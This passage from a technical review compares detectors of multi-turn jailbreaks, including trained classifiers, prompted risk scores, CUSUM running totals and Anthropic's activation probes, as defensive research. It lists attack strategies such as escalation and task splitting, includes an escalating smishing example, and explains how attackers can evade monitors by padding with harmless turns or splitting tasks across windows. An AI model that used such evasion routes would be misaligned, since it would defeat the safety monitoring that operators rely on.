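The saving could be much larger in live use. A turn's embeddings do not depend on the other turns, so a system can store them. When a new message arrives, the encoder processes at most 256 new tokens, and only the second network runs again on the whole conversation.

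### Training data and labels

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, of which 50,287 were safe and 48,339 were jailbreaks. The ordinary safe conversations came from four public collections: UltraChat (synthetic dialogues), WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT), ShareGPT (ChatGPT conversations that users chose to publish), and OASST2 (dialogues written by volunteers). The team added hard negatives to these.

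The jailbreaks fall into eight categories:

| Category | Training conversations | Share of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Framing and disguise | 24,392 | 50.5% |
| Escalating manipulation | 9,839 | 20.4% |
| Gradual escalation | 4,986 | 10.3% |
| Refusal persistence | 4,657 | 9.6% |
| Task decomposition | 2,095 | 4.3% |
| Prompt injection and other strategies | 1,214 | 2.5% |
| Sudden adversarial insertion | 903 | 1.9% |
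| Context narrowing | 253 | 0.5% |

A conversation is labelled a jailbreak if any assistant turn contains harmful content that the user obtained through manipulation, and safe otherwise. An attack that the assistant refuses at every step is therefore labelled safe, and the same series of requests could get either label depending on which model answered them.

This rule doesn't quite suit a detector that runs before the assistant replies. If an earlier reply in the transcript is already harmful, the flag comes too late to prevent it. Otherwise, the detector has to predict from the user's request whether the assistant will comply. An operator might prefer to know about any jailbreak attempt, whether or not it will succeed.

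The team first trained only the second network, for two passes through the data, leaving the encoder unchanged. They then trained both networks together for four more passes, adjusting the encoder in steps 20 times smaller than those for the second network. Small steps reduce the risk that the encoder will lose its existing language ability, while still letting the two networks adapt to each other. The joint stage gave better results than leaving the encoder unchanged.

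The design can also score each turn, but the team switched off the part of the training loss that would have taught it to do so. The detector therefore learned only from labels on whole conversations, which did not mark the turn at which a conversation became dangerous, and its verdict does not direct a human reviewer to that turn. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector designed for this problem, TurnGate, which looks for the earliest turn at which the user has been given enough to do harm.

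### Results against prompted models

The test set contained 14,038 conversations, of which 8,182 were safe and 5,856 were jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues compared their detector with three Claude models and with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, which they used in three ways. In one, Llama received only the last four turns. In the other two, it analysed the full conversation three times, looking for the user's intent, the potential harm and known jailbreak tactics. One of these versions flagged a conversation if any analysis was positive, and the other required at least two positive analyses.

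| Detector | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 91.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 91.7% | 3.8% |
| Llama, any of three analyses | 47.1% | 85.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama, at least two of three | 37.0% | 89.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama, last four turns only | 36.2% | 88.5% | 3.4% |

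The detector caught about 5,390 of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 230 safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's flagship Opus model, missed more than twice as many jailbreaks and produced twice as many false flags. Since the detector did better on both kinds of error, a different choice of threshold cannot explain its lead. (The precision figures apply to a test set in which 42% of conversations were jailbreaks, far more than in ordinary traffic.)

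The detector's lead over Opus 4.7 is somewhat larger than the paper claims. The paper reports F1 scores of 0.939 for the detector and 0.869 for Opus 4.7, a gap of 0.07. But the precision and recall published for Opus 4.7 give an F1 of 0.840. Averaging the F1 for jailbreaks with the F1 for safe conversations gives 0.869, so the paper seems to have compared two different measures. With the same measure for both, the gap is 0.10.

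A bigger problem with the comparison is that the team trained their own detector on almost 100,000 labelled examples, while the other models were only prompted. Because the prompted models weren't trained on examples labelled by the team's rule, they might reasonably flag a determined attack that the assistant had refused throughout, and the test would count that as a mistake.

The comparison is still useful to an operator, because prompted detectors are a practical alternative. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, a filter that developers can add to their own applications, uses a language model to check the conversation history for gradual escalation. The results suggest that an operator with enough labelled conversations could do better with a small trained model. They don't show that the hierarchical design beats joining all the turns into one text, because none of the alternatives was trained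 on the same data with all the turns joined. The Llama version that received joined turns received only the last four.

### What each part contributes

Hu and colleagues removed parts of the second network one at a time to find out which ones matter, testing each version on the same 14,038 conversations. In the simplest version, they replaced the second network with mean pooling and classified the average of the turn summaries.

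| Version | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% |
| Self-attention only | 90.8% | 92.7% | 5.1% |
| Cross-attention only | 78.3% | 95.0% | 3.0% |
| Mean pooling | 75.6% | 92.1% | 4.6% |

Mean pooling caught 16.5 percentage points fewer jailbreaks than the full detector. One dangerous request among 20 harmless turns hardly changes the pooled result, just as it hardly changes an average of message scores. Mean pooling also ignores order, as Sentinel's skewness does. The experiment doesn't separate these two weaknesses, so we can't tell how much of the full detector's gain comes from recognising a sequence and how much from picking out the few turns that matter. *SpecGuard* argues that the verdicts of ordinary moderation models ignore order even when their input includes the full history.

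Self-attention accounts for most of the improvement in recall, but by itself it wrongly flagged 5.1% of safe conversations, compared with 2.8% for the full detector. According to the paper, this is because a harmless set of instructions can develop much like an attack, with each request more specific than the last. Cross-attention lets the detector check the actual words, which helps distinguish someone learning to set up a home network from someone planning to break into one.

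Even with mean pooling, a crude way of combining turns, the small trained model came close to Claude Opus 4.7 on recall (75.6% against 78.3%) and had a slightly lower false-positive rate. Training on the task apparently made up for most of the difference in general ability between the two models, and adding attention between turns then put the small model ahead.

The number of layers mattered much less. Recall was 90.3% with one layer, 91.3% with two, 89.8% with three, 92.1% with four and 91.5% with five. This uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs can change recall by a point or so. If the team chose four layers because of these results, the headline figures are slightly inflated, because they come from the version that scored best of five on the test set.

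#### What the attention weights show

Hu and colleagues also examined the extra position's attention in 500 jailbreaks and 500 safe conversations. In safe conversations, about 40% of its self-attention went to the first three turns. In jailbreaks, it was spread more evenly, and later turns received more. The contrast was greater for cross-attention, where turn 21 received 16 times as much weight in jailbreaks as in safe conversations. The highest ratios were on the user's turns. They interpret this as a sign that the network has learned to detect escalation.

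A difference in conversation length could more simply explain at least part of the pattern. A ten-turn conversation cannot give any weight to turn 21, so if the jailbreaks were longer on average, late turns would receive more weight among them even if the network treated every turn alike. The sample required at least four turns per conversation, but the paper describes no attempt to match the lengths of the two groups. The ablations are better evidence that attention between turns is useful, because they measure its effect on errors.

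### How new the test conversations were

The test conversations differ only partly in kind from the training data, although the paper describes the test as out-of-distribution. UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OASST2 supplied the ordinary safe conversations for training and 81% of the safe conversations in the test. Of the jailbreaks in the test, 55% were synthetic conversations produced for the test, and several of their types, including gradual escalation and context narrowing, also appear in the training set.

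The team removed duplicates by dropping any test conversation that matched a training conversation in full, in its first two or more turns, in its last two or more turns, or in its first or last user message. These rules catch copies, but not paraphrases or new conversations written to the same recipe. As with Vogt's early warnings, the detector may have learned partly to recognise where a conversation came from, which is a common risk with synthetic data.

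The overall false-positive rate of 2.8% also depends on the mix of safe conversations. Only about 1,440 of the 8,182 were hard negatives or discussions of sensitive subjects such as penetration testing, in which someone tests a system's security by attacking it. The rate for this group could be much higher than the average, up to 16% if all 230 or so false flags were in it. For a company whose customers are security researchers, this group's rate matters more than the average.

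#### Long conversations and long turns

When a conversation exceeds 24 turns, the detector drops the oldest turns. This probably does little harm with an escalating attack, since the most dangerous requests come last. It is more serious if someone splits a forbidden task into parts, because the detector may have dropped the early parts by the time the last one arrives. An operator can keep a flag active after the turns that caused it are dropped, but that won't help if the attacker adds so much small talk between the parts that no 24-turn stretch contains enough of them to trigger a flag.

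The test provides little evidence about such cases because its conversations had a median of 8 turns and a maximum of 102. Vogt's complete grooming chats averaged about 2,000 messages, so a detector with this limit could process only roughly 1% of a chat of that length at a time.

The limit of 256 tokens per turn may matter more often. The test conversations averaged about 1,962 tokens and 9.3 turns, or about 210 tokens per turn. Assistants usually write more than users, so many of their replies were probably over the limit. If harmful instructions begin after the first 256 tokens of a reply, the detector will miss them and assess later requests without that information.

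### LLaVAShield: separate verdicts on the user and the assistant

If a classifier gives each conversation a single label, a refused attack and an innocent chat get the same one. LLaVAShield, a moderation model for conversations that include images, avoids this by judging the user and the assistant separately. It is a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, which means it accepts both images and text.

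The model takes instructions, a list of policies and the full conversation as input, with the images numbered so that it can keep track of them. The default list has eight broad policies, on subjects such as violence, self-harm and privacy, and includes what each permits and prohibits. For each side of the conversation, the model produces a verdict of safe or unsafe, the policy violated, if any, and a written explanation.

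*LLaVAShield* found that the explanations had little effect on accuracy. Without them, F1 fell slightly for the user and rose slightly for the assistant. The explanations do give a reviewer something to check, unlike the Zscaler detector's single probability. However, the model must process the whole conversation as one sequence and then write out its answer, and the paper acknowledges that this becomes less efficient as conversations grow longer.

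#### A dataset made by an automated attacker

The training data came from MMDS, a dataset the team built because they knew of no suitable one. They began with 348 harmful goals, most written by a language model, and found images to match. An attacking model then tried to achieve each goal in conversation with GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-VL-72B, using images in place of incriminating words. A third model scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harm and for progress towards the goal.

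The attacker used Monte Carlo tree search to try several continuations, return to the most promising one and branch out from there. In a comparison on 60 goals, it reached the maximum harm score 46 times with this search and 28 times when following one line of questioning at a time.

After filtering, the team had 756 unsafe conversations, which three safety analysts labelled by majority vote. The team added 2,000 safe conversations from MMDU-45k, a public collection, and 1,728 altered copies, for a total of 4,484. In some copies, a model had rewritten the assistant's harmful replies as safe ones. In others, the team had removed the policy that the conversation violated and changed the label to safe, so that LLaVAShield would learn to apply only the policies on its list.

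The test set of 330 conversations shows why separate verdicts on the user and the assistant are useful. The user's messages were unsafe in 170 conversations and the assistant's in 129, so in 41 the assistant replied acceptably to a harmful request. Under Hu and colleagues' labelling rule, all 41 would count as safe.

#### Results, and what happened on other data

On the test set, LLaVAShield caught 91.8% of the unsafe users without flagging any of the 160 safe ones. It caught 87.6% of the unsafe assistants, and 97.4% of the assistants it flagged were unsafe. The best prompted model, GPT-5-mini, caught 60.6% of the unsafe users and 64.3% of the unsafe assistants.

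The team also tested three narrower moderation models on the 129 conversations in which both sides were unsafe. One judged only images, one judged only text, and one judged a single turn at a time. At least one of the three flagged the user in 50 of the conversations (38.8%), while LLaVAShield flagged the user in 116 (89.9%). The narrower models evidently missed a lot of harm that depended on combining words and images across turns, although LLaVAShield also had an advantage because it was trained on conversations from the same automated attacker.

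Another test used 50 conversations in which both LLaVAShield and GPT-5-mini had correctly flagged the user and the assistant. The researchers removed the violated policies from the list, so that the right verdict became "safe". LLaVAShield then flagged none of them, while GPT-5-mini still flagged 30% of the users and 34% of the assistants. The ability to adapt to a changed policy list would be valuable to an operator who wants different rules for a children's game and a medical service.

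The model needed two groups of training examples to learn this. In the first, the violated policies were removed from the list. In the second, only irrelevant policies were removed, so the label stayed unsafe. Without the first group, accuracy on cases of the first kind was zero. With the first group but not the second, accuracy on cases of the second kind fell to 2%, presumably because the model had learned that a shortened list meant "safe". With both groups, accuracy was 100% on the first kind and 84% on the second.

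LLaVAShield wrongly flagged no safe users in its original test, where the safe conversations came from the same collection as those in its training data. On 1,000 harmless conversations from WildChat, it flagged 15.1% of users and 13.0% of assistants, compared with 3.8% and 8.3% for GPT-5-mini. The paper calls these rates practical, but a service that wrongly flagged one user in seven would need a very mild response to a flag. Hu and colleagues included WildChat in their training data, which may partly explain their low false-positive rate, and that rate could also rise on an operator's own traffic.

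Recall held up better. LLaVAShield caught 87.8% of the attacks in one outside collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, 99.1% in another, and 15 of 16 that two experts wrote by hand.

*SingGuard* (2026), a paper on a competing model from Ant Group, tested LLaVAShield on eight sets of conversations with images. LLaVAShield had the highest F1 of any open model on five of them, including MMDS, where it scored 0.99 for users and 0.97 for assistants. The MMDS scores may be too high, because *SingGuard* gives the test set's size as 4,484, which is the size of the entire dataset, including the part used to train LLaVAShield. On two sets from other sources, SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V, LLaVAShield's F1 was only 0.59 and 0.64. No model scored above 0.79 on SPA-VL, but one older moderation model reached 0.92 on BeaverTails-V.

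## Running risk scores computed turn by turn

The Zscaler detector and LLaVAShield were both trained on thousands of labelled conversations. An operator without such data can instead ask an existing language model a few fixed questions after each message and combine the answers with a formula. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to defend against jailbreaks that unfold over several messages.

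### How THRD works

THRD computes a score for every exchange. When message i arrives, a prompted model rates its risk from 1 to 5. This rating, R_i, applies only to the newest message, though the prompt covers signs of preparation as well as open harm.

A second prompt is used to check the conversation so far for role-play set-ups, topics that become steadily more sensitive, and earlier requests that together lead towards a harmful goal. The model then outputs a verdict of safe or unsafe.

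A third prompt is used to judge whether the assistant's reply may help someone do harm later, even if it breaks no rule. This check runs after the user has received the reply, and only in some cases, such as when the message was rated medium or the conversation is at a late stage. Ma and colleagues reason that one partly helpful reply is rarely a serious breach, so THRD lets it through and raises the next message's score.

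The decision module turns the verdicts into numbers. Let H_(i-1) be γ if the history verdict at the previous exchange was unsafe, and 0 if it was safe. Let E_(i-1) be γ if the previous reply might help someone do harm, and 0 otherwise. With constants α and β as the weights of the two verdicts, the score F_i is

Ω_i = √(α H_(i-1)² + β E_(i-1)²)

Λ_i = 1 - (R_i - 1) / 4

F_i = R_i + Λ_i Ω_i

Ω_i is the combined evidence from the previous exchange, and Λ_i determines how much of it counts. Λ_i falls from 1 for a message rated 1 to 0 for a message rated 5, so earlier evidence matters most when the new message looks harmless.

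If the scores have not fallen over three exchanges (F_(i-2) ≤ F_(i-1) ≤ F_i), the module adds a penalty, δ. The assistant answers normally if the result is at most 2.0, answers under extra safety instructions if it is between 2.0 and 3.5, and refuses if it is above 3.5. After one refusal, THRD refuses every later message in the conversation without assessing it.

The only numbers that carry over between turns are the last exchange's two verdicts and the scores for the trend check, so F_i is not a running total, although the paper describes the process as accumulating risk. THRD's longer memory comes from the second prompt, which includes the full history every time.

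### A worked conversation

The values here are made up, with α = β = 0.5, γ = 2 and δ = 0.3. A user asks an assistant for help with text messages about parcel deliveries.

| Exchange | Request | R_i | Verdicts from the previous exchange | Ω_i | F_i | With penalty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why people fall for fake delivery texts | 2 | None | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Normal |
| 2 | How couriers word real ones | 1 | Both clear | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Normal |
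| 3 | A sample text about an unpaid customs fee | 2 | Both clear | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Normal |
| 4 | A more urgent version with space for a link | 2 | Reply may help someone do harm | 1.41 | 3.06 | 3.36 | Cautious |
| 5 | Twenty variations that spam filters won't match | 3 | History unsafe, reply may help someone do harm | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.30 | Refusal |

At exchange 4, Λ is 0.75, so F = 2 + 0.75 × 1.41 = 3.06. The scores have risen from 1.00 to 2.00 to 3.06, which triggers the penalty. At exchange 5, Λ is 0.5 and F = 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.00, already enough for a refusal.

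No message has a rating above 3, so none would lead to a refusal by itself. Because THRD checks each reply after the user receives it, the user already has the sample text from exchange 3. According to the printed equations, the history verdict also arrives one exchange late. If the fifth message makes the plan obvious, only that message's own rating can reflect this before the assistant replies. THRD will then refuse the sixth message even if it is a harmless request, such as one for a pancake recipe.

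### Tests against automated attackers

Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The automated attackers were X-Teaming, in which several models plan and refine an attack together, and Tempest, which explores a tree of possible continuations. GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded.

The comparison defences, PROACT and SAGE, were designed for single messages, and the team applied them separately at each exchange. The attack columns show the attacker's success rate on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful goals. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless prompts from XSTest, many of which contain alarming words, as in "kill the process".

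| Model | Defence | X-Teaming | Tempest | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 100% | 84.3% | 9.6% |
| | PROACT | 63.5% | 2.6% | 19.7% |
| | SAGE | 86.2% | 4.9% | 61.2% |
| | THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 86.7% | 84.7% | 16.0% |
| | PROACT | 47.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% |
| | SAGE | 17.5% | 6.7% | 99.6% |
| | THRD | 1.6% | 0.6% | 18.8% |

On 100 goals from another collection, AdvBench, THRD held both attackers' success rates to between 0.2% and 1.3%. It lowered the models' scores in general knowledge and school mathematics by at most 1.5 percentage points.

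THRD's advantage is largest against X-Teaming. Against Tempest, defences that assess each exchange separately did almost as well, so some multi-turn attacks evidently contain a message that looks bad by itself. The comparison did not include a classifier that reads the whole conversation, which would have been a harder test.

The figures for harmless prompts come from XSTest, which consists of single prompts, so the history verdict, the trend penalty and the permanent refusal never affect them. Ma and colleagues trace most of the false refusals to the message rating, and they report results for the best of several wordings of the rating prompt. It remains unknown how often THRD would refuse a harmless user at some point in a 30-message conversation.

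#### What each part contributes

The team also removed parts of THRD and repeated the X-Teaming attacks on Llama-3-8B.

| Version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Full system | 1.6% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.2% |
| Without the reply check | 17.1% |
| Without the message rating | 25.4% |
| Without the history verdict | 26.1% |
| Without the history verdict and the reply check | 33.3% |

The message rating alone reduced the attack success rate from 86.7% to 33.3%, and the history and reply checks stopped most of the remaining attacks. This result is better evidence for using the history than the paper's finding that more than 70% of attacks were first refused at the second exchange or later, because a per-message scorer would also have received those later messages.

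Permanent refusal helps because X-Teaming keeps trying after a refusal and sometimes gets through.

The paper also argues that the order of the history matters. With the history shuffled before the second prompt, the success rate of Tempest attacks on AdvBench goals rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. But with 100 goals, half a percentage point is half a goal, too small a difference to settle the question. The prompts seem to have mattered far more in this test than the formulas for Λ and Ω. Changing the formulas made little difference, and all seven versions kept the success rate below 2%, including one in which earlier evidence always counted in full.

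### A conversation as a path

A cheaper way to follow a conversation is to measure how its subject moves. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, convert each message into an embedding. A conversation of N messages then becomes a path through the points v_1, ..., v_N. The basic measurements are

L = Σ ‖v_(i+1) - v_i‖

D = ‖v_N - v_1‖

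directness = D / L

L is the length of the path and D is the distance between its ends. Three steps of length 1 in a straight line give L = 3, D = 3 and a directness of 1. Three steps around the sides of a square also give L = 3, but D is 1, so the directness is one third.

The other measurements include the average step, the variation between steps, and circularity, which is meant to show whether the conversation returns to earlier topics. Another group treats each dimension of the embedding as a time series and includes the longest run of values that never rise and whether unusual values come early or late. A simple classifier, such as logistic regression, combines all of these measurements for the user's messages, the assistant's messages and the whole conversation.

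The classifier had to predict which of 7,525 attacks on four models would succeed. The attacks came from Crescendo, an automated attacker that starts with harmless questions and escalates. Each attack could last up to eight exchanges, and 69.6% succeeded.

#### Separating length from shape

The first results looked almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.991. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so random scores would give 0.5.

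Conversation length explained the result. Every failed attack used all eight exchanges, while successful ones ended after 3.3 on average. Removing the number of exchanges as an input didn't help, because L grows with every message and gave the classifier the same information. Mishra and colleagues found a clearer case in CoSafe, a public collection where every gradual attack has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one, so counting messages is enough to get a perfect score.

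Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the first six exchanges of attacks that had lasted at least that long. AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. To estimate how much of the original result came from length, they used a model in which

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

d² = d_length² + d_shape²

Here d measures how far apart the scores of successful and failed attacks are, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to d = 3.35, and an AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to d = 0.74. Shape therefore accounts for about 5% of d² and length for the other 95%. The calculation assumes normally distributed features and no correlation between length and shape among attacks with the same outcome. It also combines results from two different groups of attacks, so the percentages are rough.

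The six-exchange set contains nearly all the failed attacks but only about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successful ones. It leaves out the quick successes, which a live system has the least time to stop.

#### How early the signal appears

The logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.70 with six exchanges, 0.65 with four, and 0.61 with only the first two. The signal from the first two exchanges was real but weak, as 31% of the attacks flagged at that point went on to succeed, compared with 22% of all attacks in the set.

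Llama Guard 4, by contrast, was no better than chance at predicting the outcome from the first four exchanges. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it is designed to recognise harmful content and was not trained to predict whether an attack would work.

A more serious limitation is that the study contains no harmless conversations. It shows that the early shape of an attack helps predict whether it will succeed, but it can't show whether that shape distinguishes an attacker from a curious student. The paths also leave out refused exchanges, because Crescendo discards them before trying again. A live system would receive those refusals, which could be more informative than the geometry.

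The paper offers a mathematical bound to explain why a short prefix is enough:

P_err(k) ≤ exp(-Δ(k)² / (8σ²))

P_err(k) is the error rate of a classifier that uses one feature of the first k exchanges. Δ(k) is the gap between the feature's averages in successful and failed attacks, and σ measures the feature's spread. The bound assumes that extreme values are rare, that the same σ applies at every k, and that after a warm-up period the gap never falls below a fixed minimum.

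The assumption about the gap already includes most of what the bound is meant to explain. The bound is also very loose. If Δ/σ is 0.74, as the length-matched results suggest, it allows an error rate of up to 93%, compared with 50% for random guessing. To guarantee an error rate of 10% or less, the gap would have to be about 4.3 times σ.

Mishra and colleagues built a related score from three measurements: how far the conversation has drifted from its opening, how much it has revealed about particular people or organisations, and whether the assistant is refusing less often. With fixed weights, this score needed no training, but its AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60 on their test sets. A small network that learned to combine such measurements over time reached 0.92 on attacks written by people, although its training conversations were synthetic.

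### How long old evidence should count

Any running score needs a rule for when to discard old evidence. Vogt's vote, for example, dropped each decision after ten more messages. If a score never discards evidence, one odd message can count against a user for the rest of a long conversation. If it discards evidence too quickly, it becomes little more than a per-message score.

An average is a poor choice even when it gives later messages more weight, as Corll shows with a short proof. If every message has the same score s, and message i has weight w_i, the average is

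Σ w_i s / Σ w_i = s

Twenty suspicious messages therefore get the same score as one. His alternative scores a conversation by taking the highest message score and adding 0.45 times the share of messages that match any suspicious phrase. It adds bonuses for matching several categories, for rising scores and for repeating nearly the same request. The rule blocks a request when the total reaches 0.7.

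Four messages that each score 0.5 give 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95, without any bonuses. If six harmless messages come first, the share of matches drops to 0.4 and the score to 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.68. In Corll's test, 15 of the 54 missed attacks had harmless openings that diluted the score in this way. The highest message score never falls, so one early message that scores 0.7 keeps the conversation above the threshold however harmless the rest is.

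CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, handles old evidence more explicitly. It's an old statistical method for noticing a lasting change in a series of measurements. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use it to add up risk across exchanges:

G_t = max(0, G_(t-1) + λ_t - κ)

The log-odds of the risk r_t at exchange t is λ_t = log(r_t / (1 - r_t)), and κ is the average of λ_t in harmless conversations. The system flags the conversation when the running total G_t reaches a threshold. An exchange with λ_t below κ reduces the total, but the total can't go below zero, so an attacker can't use a long innocent opening to offset the risk of later exchanges.

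SafeDream keeps a running total of risk, using a small trained module that reads a language model's internal activations. When the total is close to the threshold, another small network simulates three more exchanges, once with typical attack messages and once with harmless ones. If the two resulting totals are far apart, the system flags the conversation early. On three test sets, SafeDream flagged attacks an average of 1.06 to 1.20 exchanges before the model complied, while five classifiers that judge each exchange separately flagged them, on average, after it had complied. SafeDream also flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations matched to the attacks by topic.

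An attacker who knows the rule can still exploit it. Suppose the threshold is 3, a risky exchange adds 1 to the total, and a mild one subtracts 0.5. Three risky exchanges in a row trigger a flag, but if the attacker follows each one with two mild exchanges, the total keeps returning to zero and never reaches the threshold. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can evade their own score by mixing in harmless messages.

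The right rate of decay also depends on the type of harm. A user's angry remark from an hour ago may be a poor guide to their current mood, but the early parts of a split-up task stay relevant, which is also why the Zscaler detector's 24-turn limit was a problem. For very long sessions, Mishra and colleagues suggest giving older disclosures less weight, which keeps the score focused on recent exposure but works poorly for task splitting. By their own analysis, their measure of declining refusals needs a full window of observations (six by default) after the decline begins, but the successful Crescendo attacks in the Bangalore study were over in about half that time.

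### Legitimate users who stay on a sensitive subject

CUSUM can flag harmless users who ask about a risky subject at length, such as a nurse who spends an hour asking about overdoses, because κ is the average score for harmless conversations in general. If each of the nurse's questions scores 0.2 above that average, the total reaches a threshold of 3 at the fifteenth exchange, even though no question is riskier than the first. Raising the threshold only postpones the flag. Raising κ would avoid it, but would also make slow attacks harder to detect.

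THRD has a similar weakness. Its trend penalty is meant to detect rising risk, but the printed condition also holds when three scores are equal. If the nurse's messages are all rated 3 and the history is clear, the score becomes 3 + δ from the third exchange. If δ is more than 0.5, THRD refuses and permanently ends the nurse's conversation. Ma and colleagues concede that permanent refusal may be too conservative for general-purpose systems and suggest a way for users to recover from a refusal.

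An operator can at least limit such errors by using whole harmless conversations to set the threshold, much as the study of image generators did with harmless runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor that raises an alarm the first time a classifier's safety score for the conversation so far falls below the threshold.

Schirmer and colleagues compared this simple threshold rule with a more elaborate statistical test that accumulates evidence from the same scores. On conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from an Anthropic model, one version of the statistical test detected the largest number of unsafe conversations, but the simple threshold raised alarms earlier. Recall stayed below 80% for all the methods, which they attribute to the underlying classifier, Llama Guard. When a classifier already uses the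 history, adding up its scores may therefore bring only a modest gain.

As with the Zscaler detector, a low overall false alarm rate can hide a high rate for a small group. A monitor that flags 5% of all safe conversations could flag half of the safe conversations with nurses.

### The cost of repeated model calls

On a single high-end consumer graphics card, THRD's checks took about 15 seconds per exchange with Qwen2.5-7B and 22 seconds with Llama-3-8B. SAGE took 5 and 8 seconds, respectively. Most of THRD's time was spent on the history prompt, which took 9.6 seconds with Qwen and 17.2 with Llama. That prompt's input grows with the conversation, so a long chat will take longer per exchange than the short attacks in the test.

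Users might not have to wait that long. The printed equations use the history and reply verdicts from the previous exchange, so both checks could run while the user reads the reply or types the next message. Only the message rating must finish before the system answers, and that took 3 to 4 seconds. Users would still notice this pause before every answer, and the operator would pay for the same amount of computation.

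Scores that need less computation avoid most of this delay. Corll's phrase-matching formula takes microseconds. SafeDream's simulation adds less than 100 milliseconds and runs only when the total is near the threshold, but SafeDream requires labelled conversations for training and access to a model's internal activations. Parloa's guard also processes the whole call at every turn, yet it typically responded in a fraction of a second. Its hardware and prompts differ from THRD's, but the result suggests that much of THRD's delay comes from its long, multi-stage analysis and that reading the history need not be slow.

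## Anthropic's exchange classifiers and activation probes

Both THRD and Parloa's guard reprocess the conversation for every message. But the chat model has already processed it to answer, and some of that work can be reused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an Anthropic system in which a tiny classifier reads Claude's internal activations while Claude writes a reply. A larger classifier runs only if the tiny one produces a suspicious score.

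The system is meant only to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its designers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful questions in a field and could help someone through a whole project.

Anthropic's earlier system took its name from a "constitution", a written set of rules about allowed and forbidden content that the company used to generate training examples. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased computing costs by 23.7%. It used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Since neither received both texts, they could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together.

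Attackers who exploited this gap often got worse answers. One attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. The large difference worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

### Judging a reply while the model writes it

An exchange classifier is a language model that receives the prompt and the reply together. It first scores the prompt alone, then updates the score after each batch of tokens Claude generates. If the score crosses the threshold, the system blocks the rest of the reply. The system stores the classifier's intermediate results for earlier text, so each batch requires computation only for the new tokens.

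This change required no special training. The team also gave the replies to their input classifier, which they had fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5. The new setup used about 50% more compute because a smaller model had previously checked the replies.

The paper describes the exchange classifier as judging replies "in their full conversational context", so it can presumably use earlier turns. However, the paper doesn't break down the results by conversation length or show whether the classifier detects a request built up slowly over 20 messages.

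### What an activation probe measures

When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers, the activations, depend on the token and on everything before it, including earlier turns. An activation probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is the list of activations from all layers at token t, W is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The result, z_t, is a logit, so the probability of harm is 1 / (1 + exp(-z_t)).

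A probe takes very little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so Anthropic needs a new one for each model it protects. A company that uses someone else's model through an ordinary API usually can't build a probe, because it doesn't receive the activations.

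### One label for the exchange, a score for every token

Anthropic's training labels apply to whole exchanges and do not mark where the harm begins, but a live probe has to produce a score after every token, before the rest of the reply is available.

Suppose exchanges A and B begin with the same harmless explanation of a chemical reaction. A continues with instructions for a weapon, while B remains a chemistry lesson. The label y is 1 for A and 0 for B. During the shared opening, the activations are identical, so the probe must give both the same probability of harm, p.

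Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training such a classifier, is -log(p) for A and -log(1-p) for B. The total is lowest at p = 0.5, so training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 on text that is entirely harmless.

A forecast of 0.5 is reasonable because one of the two exchanges becomes harmful. But a system that blocks replies must detect whether harm has already appeared. If it acted on the forecast, it might cut off the chemistry lesson because the other exchange later became harmful.

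#### Smoothing the scores

The researchers made two changes to the training. One was to replace each token's logit with the average over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t-1) + ... + z_(t-M+1)) / M

Anthropic used a window of M = 16 tokens. If 15 tokens in the window have a logit of -3 and one has a logit of 9, the average is -2.25, so the single high logit does not make the text look harmful. In live use, the system instead uses an exponential moving average, which gradually reduces the influence of older tokens and requires storing only one number between tokens.

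Sixteen tokens are about a dozen words. Unlike SafeDream's running total, the smoothed score is not designed to add up evidence across turns. If the probe responds to something from much earlier in the conversation, that information must come from the activations.

#### Weighting the loss

The other change was to give more weight to the tokens that the probe rates as most suspicious:

L = Σ w_t ℓ(y, z̄_t)

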